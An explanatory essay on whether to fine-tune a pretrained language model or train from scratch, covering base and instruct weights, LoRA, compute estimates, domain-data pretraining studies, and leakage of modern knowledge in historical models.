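# Fine-tuning a pretrained language model or training from scratch, and the damage done by narrow training data

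## Base models, instruct models and the choice of starting weights

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Companies and research institutes train general-purpose models on trillions of tokens. Many people want a narrower model, such as one that reads radiology reports or answers a company's support tickets. They usually take an existing model and train it further on a much smaller collection of text, and less often train a new one from scratch. Either way, they have to choose the starting weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. That choice determines most of the cost of training and most of what the model can do when it is first used. It also affects how much damage narrow training data can do. The two main risks are overfitting (getting better on the training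 examples but worse on unseen ones of the same kind) and forgetting (losing earlier abilities).

### Architecture and weights

An architecture specifies how many layers a network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the network that hold everything the model has learned. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. The smaller version has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers to represent each token at each layer, and 32 attention heads, which let one position in a text draw on earlier positions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It has about seven billion weights, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

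The phrase training "from an existing architecture" is misleading, because it means copying only a model's design and filling it with random numbers, so nothing the original model learned is kept. Training from scratch normally works this way, since few people invent a new design, and there is some evidence that they lose little by reusing an old one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied the shape of their networks while holding the number of parameters roughly fixed. A network of 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Their largest networks had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is small now, but the choice of starting weights still deserves more thought than the choice of architecture.

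### What happens during training

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." During training the model receives "The cat sat on the" and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If "mat" got a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; if it got 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A model with random weights spreads its probability more or less evenly. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model like theirs starts near ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Every position counts, which means the same sentence also trains the model to expect "cat" after "The" and "sat" after "The cat". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the objective, averaged over all the training texts, as

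L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t.

For each weight, the training program works out which way a small change would lower the loss and nudges the weight that way. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then fell to a tenth of that. Each step averaged the loss over about 4.2 million tokens, and pretraining took about 1.4 million steps.

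An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Over three epochs, the model trains on the cat sentence three times. Olmo 3's pretraining data contained so much text that one epoch was enough. Somebody with a few hundred pages of specialised material will be tempted to run many more epochs.

Suppose that after many epochs the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.99 as the next word after "The cat sat on the". It may have learned something about cats and floors, or it may have memorised the sentence. Researchers can't distinguish between these from the loss on that sentence, so they also measure the loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. A low loss on an unseen sentence such as "The dog lay on the rug" would show that the model had learned more than the original sentence. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose.

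### From random weights to an assistant

A base model is what comes out of next-token training on a large body of text. An instruct model is a base model that has gone through post-training, the further stages that teach it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct passed through these:

| Stage | Training material | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
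| Pretraining, from random weights | 5.93 trillion tokens: web pages, academic papers, code | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, with many long documents | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| *Base model ends here* | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens of worked answers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
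| Supervised fine-tuning on direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference training | 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and general chat prompts | not listed here |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on example responses to instructions. Preference training, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The later stages raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after preference training and 87.3 at the end.

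The midtraining mix deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces, so a modern base model has usually seen many questions with answers. The SFT stage for direct answers started from a model already trained for reasoning rather than from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues tried it with and without the reasoning stage first, and including that stage raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The resulting model still gave short answers with no leftover reasoning traces.

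### The same prompt, two kinds of output

Lambert gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues the text as if it were a web page, moving on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training that base model, answers in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms.

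In practice, base and instruct models rarely receive exactly the same input. An instruct model expects a chat template, a set of special markers showing where the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. For its Llama models, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) puts the instruction inside that template for the instruct version and gives the base version a start-of-text marker and the bare instruction. It sometimes rewords the instruction for the base version, because base models often need a context to continue and do poorly with a direct command. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) splits the formats the same way. This is sensible, but it means many published differences between base and instruct models mix the effect of the weights with the effect of the format.

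Base models can also follow instructions better than Lambert's example suggests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a base model and an instruct model were asked for lists of 20 items whose frequencies should match a target distribution. The lists were scored by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The base model was within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five, while the instruct model was within 0.10 on all five.

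Instruction tuning seems to leave much of a model's processing of plain text unchanged and to alter how the later layers process instructions. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the activations (the numbers each layer passes on) of the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in each model, then checked how far the two models agreed on those neighbours. The models agreed well at every depth on ordinary web text, but agreement dropped sharply in the later layers on prompts written to test instruction following.

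Lambert thinks light post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model gained in pretraining. He cites OLMoE, a small Allen Institute model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. He does not think this makes post-training superficial, and he expects his view to fit less well as laboratories spend more computation on reinforcement learning. In practice, someone who starts from an instruct model gets skills that a small private dataset is unlikely to reproduce.

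### Ways of training a model further

Fine-tuning trains existing weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Continued pretraining is further next-token training on plain text, usually from a new domain, such as a hospital's notes or a country's case law. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example responses.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small change to add to them. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, and training updates only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of B and the height of A), that means learning 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%.

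### The four starting points

Anyone who wants a specialised model can begin from:

1. Random weights in an existing architecture.
2. A base model.
3. An instruct model.
4. A base model and its instruct model together: learn an update on the base, then add that update to the instruct model.

The fourth option, grafting, sounds odd until one writes it down. Let θ_base and θ_inst be the released weights, and let θ′_base be the base weights after fine-tuning on the new data. The grafted model is

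θ_new = θ_inst + (θ′_base − θ_base).

Because both models share an architecture and an ancestor, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so their weights can be meaningfully subtracted. Rearranging the terms gives θ_new = θ′_base + τ, where τ = θ_inst − θ_base is the instruction difference. Adding the new knowledge to the instruct model therefore gives the same weights as adding the instruction difference to the updated base model. The instruction difference can also be scaled. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* adds ατ to the base weights for six values of α, from 0 (the base model) through 1 (the released instruct model) to 1.25 (beyond the instruct model). Every version gets the same prompt with three worked examples, so only the weights vary.

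All four options are available only when the developer has released the base model. Microsoft released Phi-4 without one, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base either. This also rules out grafting, which needs a base model to learn the update on and to subtract, and leaves only the instruct model or random weights. Models offered only through an API are even less suitable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) runs its main tests on open weights because closed models provide no base to compare with.

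Other developers also release checkpoints from between the base and final instruct models. *Represented but misread* (2026) draws on OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, all of which come with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the same for a model trained on AMD hardware. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, six of them made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model without SFT. Such releases make it possible to start fine-tuning from an intermediate stage as well as from the base or instruct model.

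### What training and generating cost

Two rules of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues cover most compute estimates. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token.

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the 6. After the forward pass, training has to compute how the loss depends on the weights and how it depends on the activations. Each of those takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which brings the total to three times 2. Training on a text therefore takes about as much compute as generating three times that much text.

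By the rule, pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 takes 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion operations, or about 2.5 × 10²³. The SFT stage on direct answers takes 1.4 × 10²⁰, about 1/1,700 as many. Training the same model for three epochs on a private dataset of 10 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, roughly 1/200,000 of the pretraining compute.

The rules need adjusting in some common cases. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so the calculation should use only the active parameters, which are 2.8 billion of 16 billion for Instella-MoE. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generation, one for a reference model that scores the same tokens, and a normal training pass, for a total of about 10 × parameters per token. The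 rules also underestimate compute for very long inputs because they leave out attention over the context. By Kaplan's formula, this attention takes as much compute as the rest of the forward pass once the context reaches twelve times the network's width, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096.

LoRA trains a tiny fraction of the parameters but cuts computation by only about a third, and its larger saving is in memory. It skips nearly all the weight-gradient computation but still needs the forward pass and the backward pass through the activations. Together these take about 4 floating-point operations per model parameter per token, compared with about 6 for full fine-tuning. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of training runs, therefore adds a term for the frozen weights.

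These costs cover only a single successful run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. About nine of those days went to post-training, although the SFT data amounted to less than 1% of the pretraining tokens. The post-training time went partly to long reinforcement learning runs and partly to trying four learning rates for SFT and evaluating the results to choose one.

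## Training from scratch or adapting a pretrained model

Most people who want a specialised model should adapt an existing one. Training from scratch becomes competitive at roughly a hundred billion tokens of suitable text, which very few organisations have. The case for adapting is weaker when the field is far from web text, because a pretrained model has seen little of it. A small model built for one field may also be cheaper to run than a large general one, which matters if it will be used heavily. A few projects must train from scratch because they need a model without modern knowledge and can't start from weights that already contain it.

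### BloombergGPT

The best-known specialised model trained from random weights is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model built by the financial data company Bloomberg. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, of which 569 billion were used in training. Although Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for decades, most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from web pages it had selected for their financial content. Company filings supplied only 14 billion tokens, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis 5 billion.

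Bloomberg mixed general and financial text because its tasks were varied, which favoured a general model, but mostly financial. Small models trained only on scientific or medical text had already beaten larger general models in their own fields. Wu and colleagues report that BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks by wide margins and kept up with them on general benchmarks. However, they compared it with other organisations' models as released, not with one of those models trained further on the same financial text. The result is therefore good evidence that the financial text helped, but much weaker evidence that Bloomberg needed to train from scratch.

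The training run took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token. That is roughly two thirds of what the smaller Olmo 3 model needed for pretraining. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, puts the cost at 650,000 GPU-hours, or $2.67 million. It also points out that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly. The newest documents in Bloomberg's financial collection were from July 2022. Fine-tuning next year's open model would cost a small fraction of the original training run, while training from scratch again would cost most of the original amount.

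### How much data pretraining replaces

Bloomberg's experience doesn't show how much domain data it takes before a pretrained model stops helping. Two years earlier, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, some from pretraining on ordinary text, and some from pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, they asked how much extra Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

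When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters had 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning, and pretraining on text was equivalent to about 1,000 times that much Python. The formula gives about 470 times for the same case, so it is better for order-of-magnitude estimates than for exact planning.

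Because α is small, the benefit of pretraining grows much more slowly than the domain data. Ten times as much Python raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so the benefit per character of real Python falls by a factor of about 6.6. Larger models gain more from pretraining, with ten times the parameters raising the effective data transferred by a factor of 2.4.

In the same formula, replacing half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. These values make pretraining on the mix worth about 11 times as much as pretraining on plain text when there is almost no Python, and about 4 times as much at 300,000 characters of Python. The match between the pretraining text and Python matters less as the amount of Python data grows.

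Pretraining hurt the smallest models, which had about one million parameters, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. They then reached a higher loss than the same models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights in a state that made it hard for the model to adapt. The pretrained small models still did worse when given 10 or 100 times the data needed to bring a model of their size within 1% of its best possible loss.

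The researchers said that better tuning might remove the problem and that large models might behave differently. They used settings chosen for training on ordinary text from random weights, and made only a few checks of other learning rates. A one-million-parameter model has very little room to store both English and Python, whereas a modern open model has thousands of times as many weights.

Later work found that larger models trained from scratch can overtake pretrained ones, but only with far more data than most private datasets contain. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained two-billion-parameter models on single languages, starting one set from random weights and the other from a checkpoint trained on many languages. The pretrained models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.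 The lower figure is 480 times the size of a 300-million-token domain dataset. Longpre and colleagues warn that the crossover point would also change with the checkpoint, because multilingual models differ in their data mixtures and length of training. They could not clearly explain why the crossover came sooner in some languages.

There may also be a limit to how much general text can help. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap" as the most that pretraining could help with a task if pretraining data were unlimited. If a task soon reaches that limit, a developer would do better collecting more domain data than looking for a model with longer pretraining. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, reach a related conclusion about small transformers that estimate demand for a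 retailer's products. In their analysis, error comes from the mismatch between pretraining and reality, from having too few real observations, and from the limits of the network. Good pretraining matters most when real observations are few, and fine-tuning matters more as they accumulate.

### Brain recordings and retinal scans

Language researchers seldom compare fine-tuning a large pretrained model with training the same architecture from scratch on the same small dataset, because the model trained from scratch is usually certain to do worse. The comparison is more common in medical fields, where models are smaller. Dozens of pretrained models now exist for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

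In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained ten of these models from both their published weights and random weights, using 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the labelled training data. The average advantage of pretraining rose from 0.4% with 2% of the data to 8.2% with all of it, and all ten models benefited when given at least 25%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining mattered most when labels are scarce.

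Chen and colleagues suggest that a pretrained EEG model needs a fair number of labelled examples before it can connect what it has learned to a particular task. This doesn't contradict the Python results, which measured data saved rather than accuracy. Pretraining can save a lot of data but improve accuracy only slightly when both models still perform badly. EEG datasets are also small even at their full size, so the experiment probably never had nearly enough data for ossification to appear. Still, the experiment suggests that having more labels isn't by itself a reason to discard pretrained weights.

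A month later, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) published a comparison less favorable to pretraining in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned five public models and one of their own on five benchmarks, with five random seeds for each pair of model and benchmark. They gave the models trained from scratch a learning rate ten times higher, because a shared rate would leave those models undertrained and make pretraining look better than it was. Pretraining did better on average in 23 of the 30 pairs, but only 5 of these gains were more than twice the variation between seeds. Many published gains from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

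Pretraining clearly harmed one model, LUNA, when it was trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease. LUNA scored 0.29 lower starting from its pretrained weights than from random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pretrained version still did worse when Jeon and colleagues gave both versions the same learning rate, at each of three rates. The training set had only 347 five-second recordings, so plentiful data had not made pretraining unnecessary. A simple classifier on top of the frozen pretrained network did no worse than one on a random network, and the damage appeared only when training changed the network's own weights.

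For EEG, the architecture can matter more than the starting weights. On a four-way test of imagined movement, a compact network designed for EEG and trained from scratch got 48% right, against 35% for the best of the fine-tuned pretrained models. Results for individual models also vary between studies. CBraMod had the largest average gain from pretraining in the tests by Jeon and colleagues, but in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) the same architecture gained only a little and BIOT gained nothing.

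In *OCT Data is All You Need*, Han and De Wilde (2025) ran a similar comparison on retinal scans. They trained an image transformer to sort scans into three diseases and a healthy class, starting either from random weights or from a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that look very different from retinal scans. With more than 2,000 training images, the scratch model reached about 91% accuracy and the pretrained one between 90.1 and 90.9%. With about 400 images, the scratch model reached 60.4% and the pretrained one 57.4%, although the pretrained model learned faster at the start.

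These differences are too small to show that training from scratch was better. The smaller test set had only about 100 images, so a three-point difference is about three images, and chance alone would move a score by about five points in either direction. The larger test set had about 400 images, but its margin of error was still wider than the gap. The study does support the conclusion that pretraining on photographs gave little lasting help with images so unlike them.

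### Mixing domain data into pretraining

A developer can also pretrain a new model on general text and include the domain data from the start, which is a middle option between adapting a pretrained model and training from scratch on domain data. In this approach, called specialised pretraining, the domain dataset makes up a small share of the tokens and is repeated many times during the run. The developer then fine-tunes the model on that dataset as usual. Bloomberg did something similar, but its domain collection was so large that it didn't need to repeat the data.

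DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this with datasets closer to what an ordinary company might own. The researchers took OLMo-1B, an older one-billion-parameter architecture from the Allen Institute, and trained it from random weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly from a general collection called Dolma. Their three domain datasets covered music written in text notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs, and each held about 300 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 long books. Domain text made up 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% of the pretraining data.

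At 5%, the model trains on 200 billion × 0.05 = 10 billion domain tokens. The dataset has only 300 million tokens, so the model goes through it about 33 times before fine-tuning begins. At 2%, it goes through the dataset about 13 times.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the domain data alone, trying several learning rates and stopping when the loss on held-out domain text no longer fell. Specialised pretraining gave a lower final loss in all three domains:

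| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed | Size of that gap, worked out from the other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% | 2.5% of loss |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% | 1.1% of loss |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% | 3.5% of loss |

The gap is the difference between ordinary models with one and three billion parameters after the same general pretraining and fine-tuning. A share above 100% means that the smaller specialised model overtook the larger ordinary one. DatologyAI's description of the result on proofs as beating the larger model "by 33%" is misleading. The 1.5% gain was 1.33 times the gap, so the gap was only about 1.1% and the small model won by roughly 0.4% of the loss. It overtook the larger model partly because the larger model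 was barely better at proofs than the ordinary small one.

Small changes in loss can still make a practical difference. With 2% domain data, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of MATH and by up to 4 points on a music theory test.

Repeating the domain text 33 times during pretraining didn't ruin the model, which is surprising because in ordinary fine-tuning the domain test loss started to rise after about 5 epochs. The difference is probably that nearly every pretraining batch is mostly general text. Each update has to fit that text too, which makes it harder to memorise the domain examples word for word, whereas ordinary fine-tuning batches contain only domain data. A model that has already seen the domain in pretraining also starts fine-tuning at a lower loss, so it needs less change and can stop before it overfits badly. It loses less of its general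 ability for the same reason. Specialised pretraining followed by fine-tuning without replay, the practice of mixing in general text, still beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with 10% replay.

#### Small datasets

The advantage depends on having enough domain text. The researchers repeated the music experiment with datasets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After a short pretraining run of 40 billion tokens, specialised pretraining helped at every dataset size, by at least 0.5%. From 120 billion tokens of pretraining onward, the advantage shrank for the two smaller datasets and could turn into a loss.

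The number of passes explains much of this. A 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens is 200 million domain tokens. That is less than one pass through the 300-million-token set, about 7 through the 30-million-token set, and 67 through the smallest set.

In another run, the researchers got better results by adding music late in pretraining than by mixing it in from the start. They trained on general text for 180 billion tokens, then made music 1% of the last 20 billion. This again comes to 200 million music tokens, or about 7 passes through the 30-million-token set. With the 3-million-token set, the model still overfitted badly. These results give a company with only a few million tokens (perhaps 20 long books) no good reason to pretrain its own model.

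The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer. For runs under 30 billion tokens, 10% music was best. By 50 billion tokens, results with 10% had begun to get worse while results with 5% were still improving, and past 240 billion tokens 2% was best. The researchers fitted a formula for overfitting under repetition to predict these turning points from shorter runs, which could let a developer avoid training a full model at every mixture.

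#### Distance from web text

To vary distance directly, the researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese. They changed how much ordinary Japanese text the models saw in pretraining and tested whether including translated sentence pairs early helped. Adding the pairs early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Reducing the share of Japanese further did not increase the improvement.

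Measuring this distance before paying for a training run would be useful, but the standard measures weren't reliable. Five of them tracked the benefit well in the Japanese experiment but gave different answers about which of music, chemistry and proofs was closest to web text. One measure, which trains a classifier to tell two collections apart, went from a correlation of +0.90 with the benefit to −0.98. An ordinary model's loss after fine-tuning did rank the three domains correctly. Three domains are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can get this number cheaply by fine-tuning an existing model first.

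### How far the result reaches

The experiment is a fair test of when to introduce domain data, because both models had the same architecture and the same 200 billion tokens of pretraining. But it doesn't test well the decision most companies face, because they can instead adapt an open model already pretrained on trillions of tokens. The smaller Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on about 30 times as many tokens as either model in this experiment.

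A competing model trained for longer would probably be much harder to beat. In the EEG benchmark, Chen and colleagues kept one architecture fixed and raised its pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours. Scores after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 percentage points on people already in the training data and by 4.2 points on new people. A collection of trillions of tokens also contains far more chemistry and mathematics than one of 200 billion, and the Japanese experiment suggests that early domain data would then add less. Specialised pretraining reduced the tokens needed by a factor of at most 1.75, which is small next to a factor of 30. The two factors measure different things, so comparing them can't settle the matter, but the burden of proof is on the company that wants to pretrain.

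The method for choosing results may also have slightly favoured specialised pretraining. The researchers stopped fine-tuning at the lowest test loss and reported that same loss, which makes any model look slightly better than it is. Both kinds of model benefited, but specialised pretraining also had several mixtures to choose from. Such a bias matters more when the differences are 1 or 2%.

DatologyAI sells data curation and has a commercial interest in showing that companies should rethink their pretraining data, so an independent replication would be useful, although the reversal with small datasets doesn't serve that interest. The effect grew with model size, from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem limited to very small models. The trend may not continue at the sizes companies now fine-tune.

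The result also does not support training on private data alone, because even the 5% mixture was 95% general text. A company that trained a new model only on its own 300 million tokens would lose the general text that seems to have made so much repetition safe.

The finding may be most useful to organisations that already pretrain models. They can include domain text in the pretraining data, where shares of up to 5% barely changed the loss on general text. Everyone else can come closest to this by continuing to pretrain an open base model on a mixture of general and domain text.

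### When a small model repays its training

The case for specialised pretraining depends on how much the model will be used, as well as on its quality. If a one-billion-parameter model can perform as well as a three-billion-parameter one, using it saves computation on every token. These savings exceed the computation used in pretraining only if the model processes enough tokens.

The rule used above for BloombergGPT gives the training costs:

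- Pretraining the small model: 6 × 1 billion × 200 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.
- Fine-tuning the small model for five epochs on 300 million tokens: 6 × 1 billion × 1.5 billion = 9 × 10¹⁸.
- Fine-tuning an existing large model for five epochs on the same data: 6 × 3 billion × 1.5 billion = 2.7 × 10¹⁹.

The small model therefore takes about 1.18 × 10²¹ more operations to produce. In use, at 2 operations per parameter, it saves 2 × (3 billion − 1 billion) = 4 billion operations on each token. Dividing the extra operations by this saving gives a break-even point of about 0.3 trillion tokens.

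The researchers put the break-even at about 1 trillion tokens. The models' sizes may account for part of the difference. The researchers made their 3B model by doubling the number of layers in the 1B model, which can at most double the number of weights. If the real ratio is two rather than three, the saving falls to 2 billion operations per token and the break-even rises to about 0.6 trillion tokens.

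The rest may come from prices, because the published comparison covers money as well as computation. A processor generating text often spends much of its time fetching weights and stored context from memory, so a model with a third of the weights won't necessarily cost a third as much to serve. For the break-even to reach 1 trillion, each token would have to save the equivalent of about 1.2 billion operations instead of 4 billion. That's plausible, but the 1.2 billion figure is inferred from the total.

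A service that handled 100,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens to read and 500 to write, would process 250 million tokens a day. Both kinds count because reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. The service would take a little over three years to reach 0.3 trillion tokens and 11 years to reach 1 trillion, by which time the model would be long out of date. A service with a hundred times the traffic would reach 1 trillion in about six weeks.

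Computing costs are modest at this size. An H100 processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, would need around 830 hours for the pretraining run. At $2 an hour, the price used earlier for Olmo 3, the run would cost about $1,700, compared with less than $40 for fine-tuning the larger model. Preparing the data and paying people to run the experiments would probably cost far more than either. Failed runs and trial mixtures also add to the computation. Training four full versions to pick the best one would raise the simple break-even from 0.3 to about 1.2 trillion tokens.

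All of this assumes that the small model can replace the large one, and that the company would otherwise use the large one. In the experiment, the small model could replace the large one for proofs, nearly could for music and couldn't for chemistry. A one-billion-parameter open model costs the same to run as the specially pretrained one, so if it does just as well after fine-tuning, the company will never recover the cost of pretraining, however much it uses the model.

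## Historical language models, where later knowledge must be absent

A modern language model can't give a historian an answer free of hindsight about how people in 1913 expected the next decade to go, because it has already learned about the First World War. For that historian, what the model doesn't know matters more than which starting point gives the lowest loss. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the problem to that of a scholar of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. They think no prompt can fully remove this hindsight from a modern model, and that fine-tuning also leaves it in place.

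Fine-tuning on books from 1800 does not reliably remove later knowledge, because the training loss only favours raising the probability of the words in those books. The books never mention motor cars, so nothing in the training data pushes the model to do badly on a sentence about them. The weights that hold this knowledge change only as a side effect of other updates. Most people who fine-tune want to avoid this forgetting, and it is too haphazard to guarantee that a particular fact has gone.

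Prompting a model to ignore later knowledge has a similar weakness. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes earlier tests that prompted a model to behave as if it had no knowledge of anything after a given year. This worked fairly well on direct questions about later facts, but much worse when later events only influenced the right answer. For example, a model might decline to say what happened in Russia in 1917 but still advise an investor in 1913 against Russian bonds.

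### Five periods, two kinds of model

*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much modern knowledge survives fine-tuning. It sorts English books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright texts, into five periods: 1750–1820, 1820–1850, 1850–1880, 1880–1910 and 1910–1940. Each period supplied 10 million training tokens, a thirtieth the size of DatologyAI's domain datasets.

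For each period, they trained a network of 345 million parameters from random weights using the BabyLlama-2 recipe, which trains two "teacher" networks on the period's text, then a third network of the same size on both the text and the teachers' predicted probabilities. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on the same text with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

The fine-tuned models were better at grammar than the models trained from scratch. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, the models trained from scratch scored between 0.70 and 0.74 (guessing would give 0.5). The fine-tuned models' scores rose from 0.81 for 1820–1850 to 0.84 for the two latest periods. Llama-3-8B scored 0.82 before any fine-tuning, so the old books made little difference to its grammar. BLiMP's sentences are in modern English, which probably lowers the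 scores of the models for the earliest periods.

Training from scratch took about 4.4 hours on one A100 processor, including both teachers, while fine-tuning a model 23 times larger took about 8 hours. But the 8 hours cover three epochs, and for the periods after 1850 the fine-tuned models were at their best after one, which would have taken less than 3 hours. The speed advantage is therefore weaker than the totals suggest, and the better reason to train from scratch is that it keeps later knowledge out of the models.

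### Measuring leakage

To test for later knowledge, Fittschen and colleagues used example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary, which records the year each sense of a word first appeared. They removed a word near the end of each sentence and checked whether it was among the model's 100 most likely completions. They dropped sentences with rare words, which left about 14,600.

For a model whose period ends in a given year, recall is the share of sentences it completes when the sense dates from that year or earlier. Leakage is the share it completes when the sense is newer. A stronger model will guess more of the newer senses from context alone, so the researchers also divide one by the other:

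recall-normalised leakage = leakage / recall

Suppose two models have a cutoff of 1820, and the test has 1,000 older senses and 200 newer ones:

| Invented model | Older senses completed | Newer senses completed | Recall | Leakage | Recall-normalised leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | 300 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Large, fine-tuned | 600 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The large model's leakage is 3.3 times the small model's, but the large model is also twice as good at the older senses. After normalisation its score is 1.7 times as high, and this remaining difference suggests modern knowledge. The small model's score isn't zero even though it has seen nothing modern, so scores are only meaningful when compared with those of a model known to have been trained on no modern text.

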